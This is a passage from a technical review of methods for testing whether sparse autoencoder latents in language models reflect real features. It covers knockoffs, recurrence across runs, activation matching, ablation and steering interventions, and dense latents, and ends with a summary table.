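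It is unclear how much this matters. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) explains that knockoffs from an estimated distribution are only approximate controls, so the false discovery rate can exceed its target. In *Deep Knockoffs* (2018), Gaussian knockoffs failed to control false discoveries for sparse variables that were weakly correlated but strongly dependent. SAE latents resemble these variables. But Fan, Gao and colleagues proved in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (2025) that Gaussian knockoffs control the false discovery rate in large samples of non-Gaussian data if W_j depends only on means and covariances. In their tests on HIV mutations, which are categorical, the rate stayed near its target of 0.2 in almost all cases. Their proof doesn't cover the SAE study, because the study calculated W_j from logistic regression coefficients, which depend on more than means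 and covariances.

*Deep Knockoffs* describes a useful check on the knockoff test, in which a researcher keeps the real latent activations, picks some latents at random, and generates artificial labels that depend only on those latents. Running the test on these labels shows how many of its selections are false. The SAE study does not report this check.

The study's knockoffs may also have been too similar to the latents. It set each latent's covariance with its knockoff to the latent's variance minus a constant, which cannot exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. If that eigenvalue were 0.01, a latent with a variance of 1 would have a correlation of at least 0.98 with its knockoff. The lasso could then barely distinguish the two, and the test would miss many real latents.

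Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. The average W_j of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average absolute W_j of the rest, but selecting the top quarter of pure Gaussian noise would give a ratio of about 2. The study interprets the most negative W_j as signs of misleading latents, although null latents should have negative values half the time. The reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the training data. All the results come from a single random draw of knockoffs, and another draw could select different latents.

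The 129 latents are still a plausible list of candidates for association with sentiment. The 10% error rate is not established, and neither is the claim that three quarters of active latents are spurious.

### Does the latent recur in another run?

Retraining the SAE tests whether a latent is "real" in a different empirical sense, and it needs no labels. This resembles stability selection in regression, except that the researcher usually changes the SAE's random starting weights rather than the data.

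Paulo and Belrose compared two SAEs by using the Hungarian algorithm to pair their latents one to one, maximizing the average cosine between partners. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the atoms. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. Between two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, 42% of latents were shared. Among nine such SAEs, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Sharing decreased with wider SAEs and larger k, and increased with longer training.

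A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. By the universal threshold, the closest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.16. But random directions are a weak baseline, because both SAEs learn from the same activations.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a harder comparison, an SAE trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. They first trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of the ordinary GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. They called a latent stable if this share was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. On the random GPT-2, the stable share fell sharply and most latents were unstable, although many of them still had high interpretability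 scores. Recurrence across SAEs therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, which interpretability scores would not have done reliably.

The random network's latents could still correspond to something. One possible explanation for the differences between runs is that 16,384 latents can cover GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens in many equally good ways.

The type of penalty also made a large difference, as these SAEs for the ordinary GPT-2 show.

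| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU, L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The L1 penalty itself seems to make latents more stable, as it also helped with massive activations. The L1 SAE with an L0 of 91 has far fewer unstable latents than the TopK SAE with an L0 of 32, though the two explain almost the same variance. Comparing the two types at a similar L0 is less informative, because the L1 SAE reconstructs worse there and might be more stable only because it learned fewer of the difficult features.

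Recurrence is still not a good way to choose λ. In both the L1 and the TopK SAEs, making the code sparser increased the share of stable latents, so maximising that share would push L0 down, even below the level at which atoms start to mix features. Such mixtures could recur in every run because they lower the loss. Likewise, the "blue square" latent in the earlier example recurs because encoding the data with it gives the lowest loss, not because the network uses it.

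A spurious latent can also recur because of the training data. In both studies, the SAEs saw the same data in the same order, so a latent that describes one unusual document could recur in every run. Training each SAE on different documents would be a stricter test.

Conversely, a real feature may fail to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues generated data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Their SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. An atom for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs, because the runs recovered the plane but divided it into different directions.

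In GPT-2, unstable latents tended to fire rarely and to respond to spelling. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. Some latents that do not recur are still easy to interpret. Paulo and Belrose found one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. A description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

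More training reduced the share of unstable latents, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues had more success by pooling the atoms from several runs, keeping the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly training a new SAE that started from them. The new SAE had fewer unstable latents and explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. During this training, some atoms moved to directions that recur less often, which suggests that these directions help reconstruction.

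### When two latents count as the same

These results depend on what counts as a match. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, distinguish three kinds of similarity: between atoms, between activations, and between effects on the network's output. The activation similarity of latents j and k is

E[h_j h_k] / √(E[h_j²] · E[h_k²])

where h_j is the activation of latent j on a token and E is the average over tokens. It is 1 if the two activations are always proportional and 0 if the latents never fire together.

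Atom and activation similarity can disagree completely, even if both SAEs reconstruct the data perfectly. Two latents might add the same direction, one in English text and the other in French, so their atoms have a cosine of 1 but their activation similarity is 0. Two other latents might always fire together but have perpendicular atoms.

One-to-one matching also has a problem when one SAE splits a latent that the other keeps whole. If the two resulting latents have the same atom and each accounts for half of the original's squared activation, each has an activation similarity of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 with the original. The Hungarian algorithm can pair the original with only one of them, so the other is left with an unrelated partner.

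Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this with optimal transport, which moves mass from one distribution to another over the smallest total distance. Each latent's mass is its share of the SAE's total squared activation, and two latents are farther apart the less similar their activations are. One latent's mass can go to several others. In a small model trained on children's stories, two latents from different runs both fired most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". The second latent received 98.75% of the first latent's mass, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's own mass. The first latent corresponds to about half of the second, so neither "shared" nor "not shared" describes the match well.

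Most of the disagreement between runs came from weak latents. In three models at two widths each, the latents with the lowest 10% of the squared activation accounted for 28% to 40% of the total transport cost, while those with the highest 50% accounted for 16% to 29%. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents tend to be rare and to have little effect.

The method also gives confidence intervals by resampling whole documents. These intervals are least reliable when a few rare documents have a large influence, which could easily happen with rare latents. Suvorikova and colleagues point out that a good match does not show that two latents mean the same thing or have the same effect on the network.

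### Does the network respond to the latent?

Testing the computational standard requires changing a latent and observing what the network does. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, did this in a toy network that stored 22 features in 8 dimensions. Bal trained a good TopK SAE with k = 4 and a deliberately poor one with k = 13, each with 128 latents. For each feature, Bal took the latent with the closest atom and asked three questions:

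- Does the latent fire when only this feature is present?
- Does setting the latent to zero reduce the network's output for this feature more than it changes the other outputs?
- Does forcing the latent on increase the output for this feature more than it changes the others?

Bal calls a match causally inert if the latent never fires when the feature is present. According to the abstract, up to 77% of the poor SAE's matches with a cosine of at least 0.90 were inert. The rest of the paper does not support this figure. It comes from 17 of all 22 features, and Bal names only one of the 17 as having a cosine above 0.90. When Bal repeated the experiment with a fully reproducible setup and counted only matches above 0.90, 3 of 18 were inert in the poor SAE (17%) and 2 of 22 in the good one (9%).

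All five inert matches have the same cause. The toy network stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the SAE learned one atom for each pair. Since a latent cannot be negative, it fires for one feature of the pair and never for the other. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the cosine, so an atom with a cosine of −0.9997 to a feature counted as a nearly perfect match. Paulo and Belrose require a positive cosine, as do Gerasimov and colleagues, so this problem doesn't affect their matches.

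The remaining evidence against geometric matching is weaker. The feature that Bal names from the first experiment had a cosine of 0.92 with its latent's atom, but the latent never fired for that feature. This can happen because a latent's encoder weights determine when it fires, and they may not respond to the feature its atom represents.

The opposite pairs also show that the three questions can have different answers. If a latent never fires for a feature, setting it to zero has no effect on that feature. But when Bal forced one of these latents to a negative value, the output for the feature rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. The atom is therefore useful for steering the network, even though you can't tell from the latent's activity when that feature is present.

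Bal then tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and law. The true directions are unknown, so Bal estimated each one from the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept. Only 7 concepts had an atom with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those 7 latents never fired for its concept. Setting the latents to zero changed predictions for words related to the concept 1.6 times as much as predictions for other concepts' words, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 5.3, so it is unclear whether these latents had any specific effect. Poor estimates of the directions may partly explain these weak results, since a single atom was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law.

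Interventions can overstate a latent's importance, as happened with the cancelling atoms in models with massive activations. They can also understate it when another latent carries the same information, because removing only one of them may have little effect.

### Dense latents

The dense latents mentioned earlier, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, are hard to interpret from the text that activates them, and some researchers suspected that they were artefacts of training. Sun and colleagues tested this by retraining:

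1. Take an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and find its dense latents.
2. Remove from every activation the part that lies in the subspace spanned by their atoms.
3. Train a new SAE on what is left, and count its dense latents.
4. As a control, repeat this with the subspace of an equal number of latents that are *not* dense.

If the training method produced dense latents regardless of the data, it should produce new ones in step 3. Instead, the new SAE had far fewer dense latents than either the original or the control, at both 16,384 and 32,768 total latents. The dense latents therefore come from something in the activations. The control matched the number of latents removed but not necessarily their variance, so removing a subspace with equal variance would be a better comparison.

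The test applies to the whole subspace, so it cannot show that any single dense latent is right. Sun and colleagues note that dense latents may span the correct subspace without individually pointing along the directions the network uses, much like the unstable latents in GPT-2. Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions, because an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

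Interventions showed that some of these latents have a function. One pair at layer 25 was strongly correlated with how uncertain the model was about the next token. Removing the pair made the model's predictions less uncertain. The change was much smaller when the researchers held the model's final normalisation step fixed, which suggests that the pair regulates the model's confidence through that step.

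Other dense latents seem to change their meaning with the context. One pair appeared to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Forcing one latent in such a pair to be active often steered the model's continuation towards the topic that latent had marked *in that text*. A test that requires one description to fit a latent everywhere would reject them.

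Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Their results show that frequent firing is not a good reason to reject a latent, but each dense latent still needs its own test.

The table summarises what each test can establish.

| Test | Null hypothesis | What a pass shows | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoffs | The latent adds nothing to the other tested latents in predicting one outcome | The latent is associated with that outcome | Knockoffs with the wrong distribution let through too many false latents |
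| Recurrence across runs | The closest atom in another run is no closer than chance would give | Training finds this direction reliably | Mixtures of features can recur, while real features in a shared subspace may not |
| Matching by activation | The two latents do not fire on the same tokens | Both latents respond to the same text | The two atoms can still point in different directions |
| Setting a latent to zero | The target output changes no more than other outputs | The network's output depends on what the latent contributes | Atoms that cancel one another look important, and duplicates look unimportant |
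| Forcing a latent on | The target output changes no more than other outputs | The network responds to the atom's direction | The latent may never fire when the feature is present |
| Retraining without a subspace | Training produces such latents whatever the activations contain | Something in the activations gives rise to these latents | The subspace can be real even if the individual latents are not |
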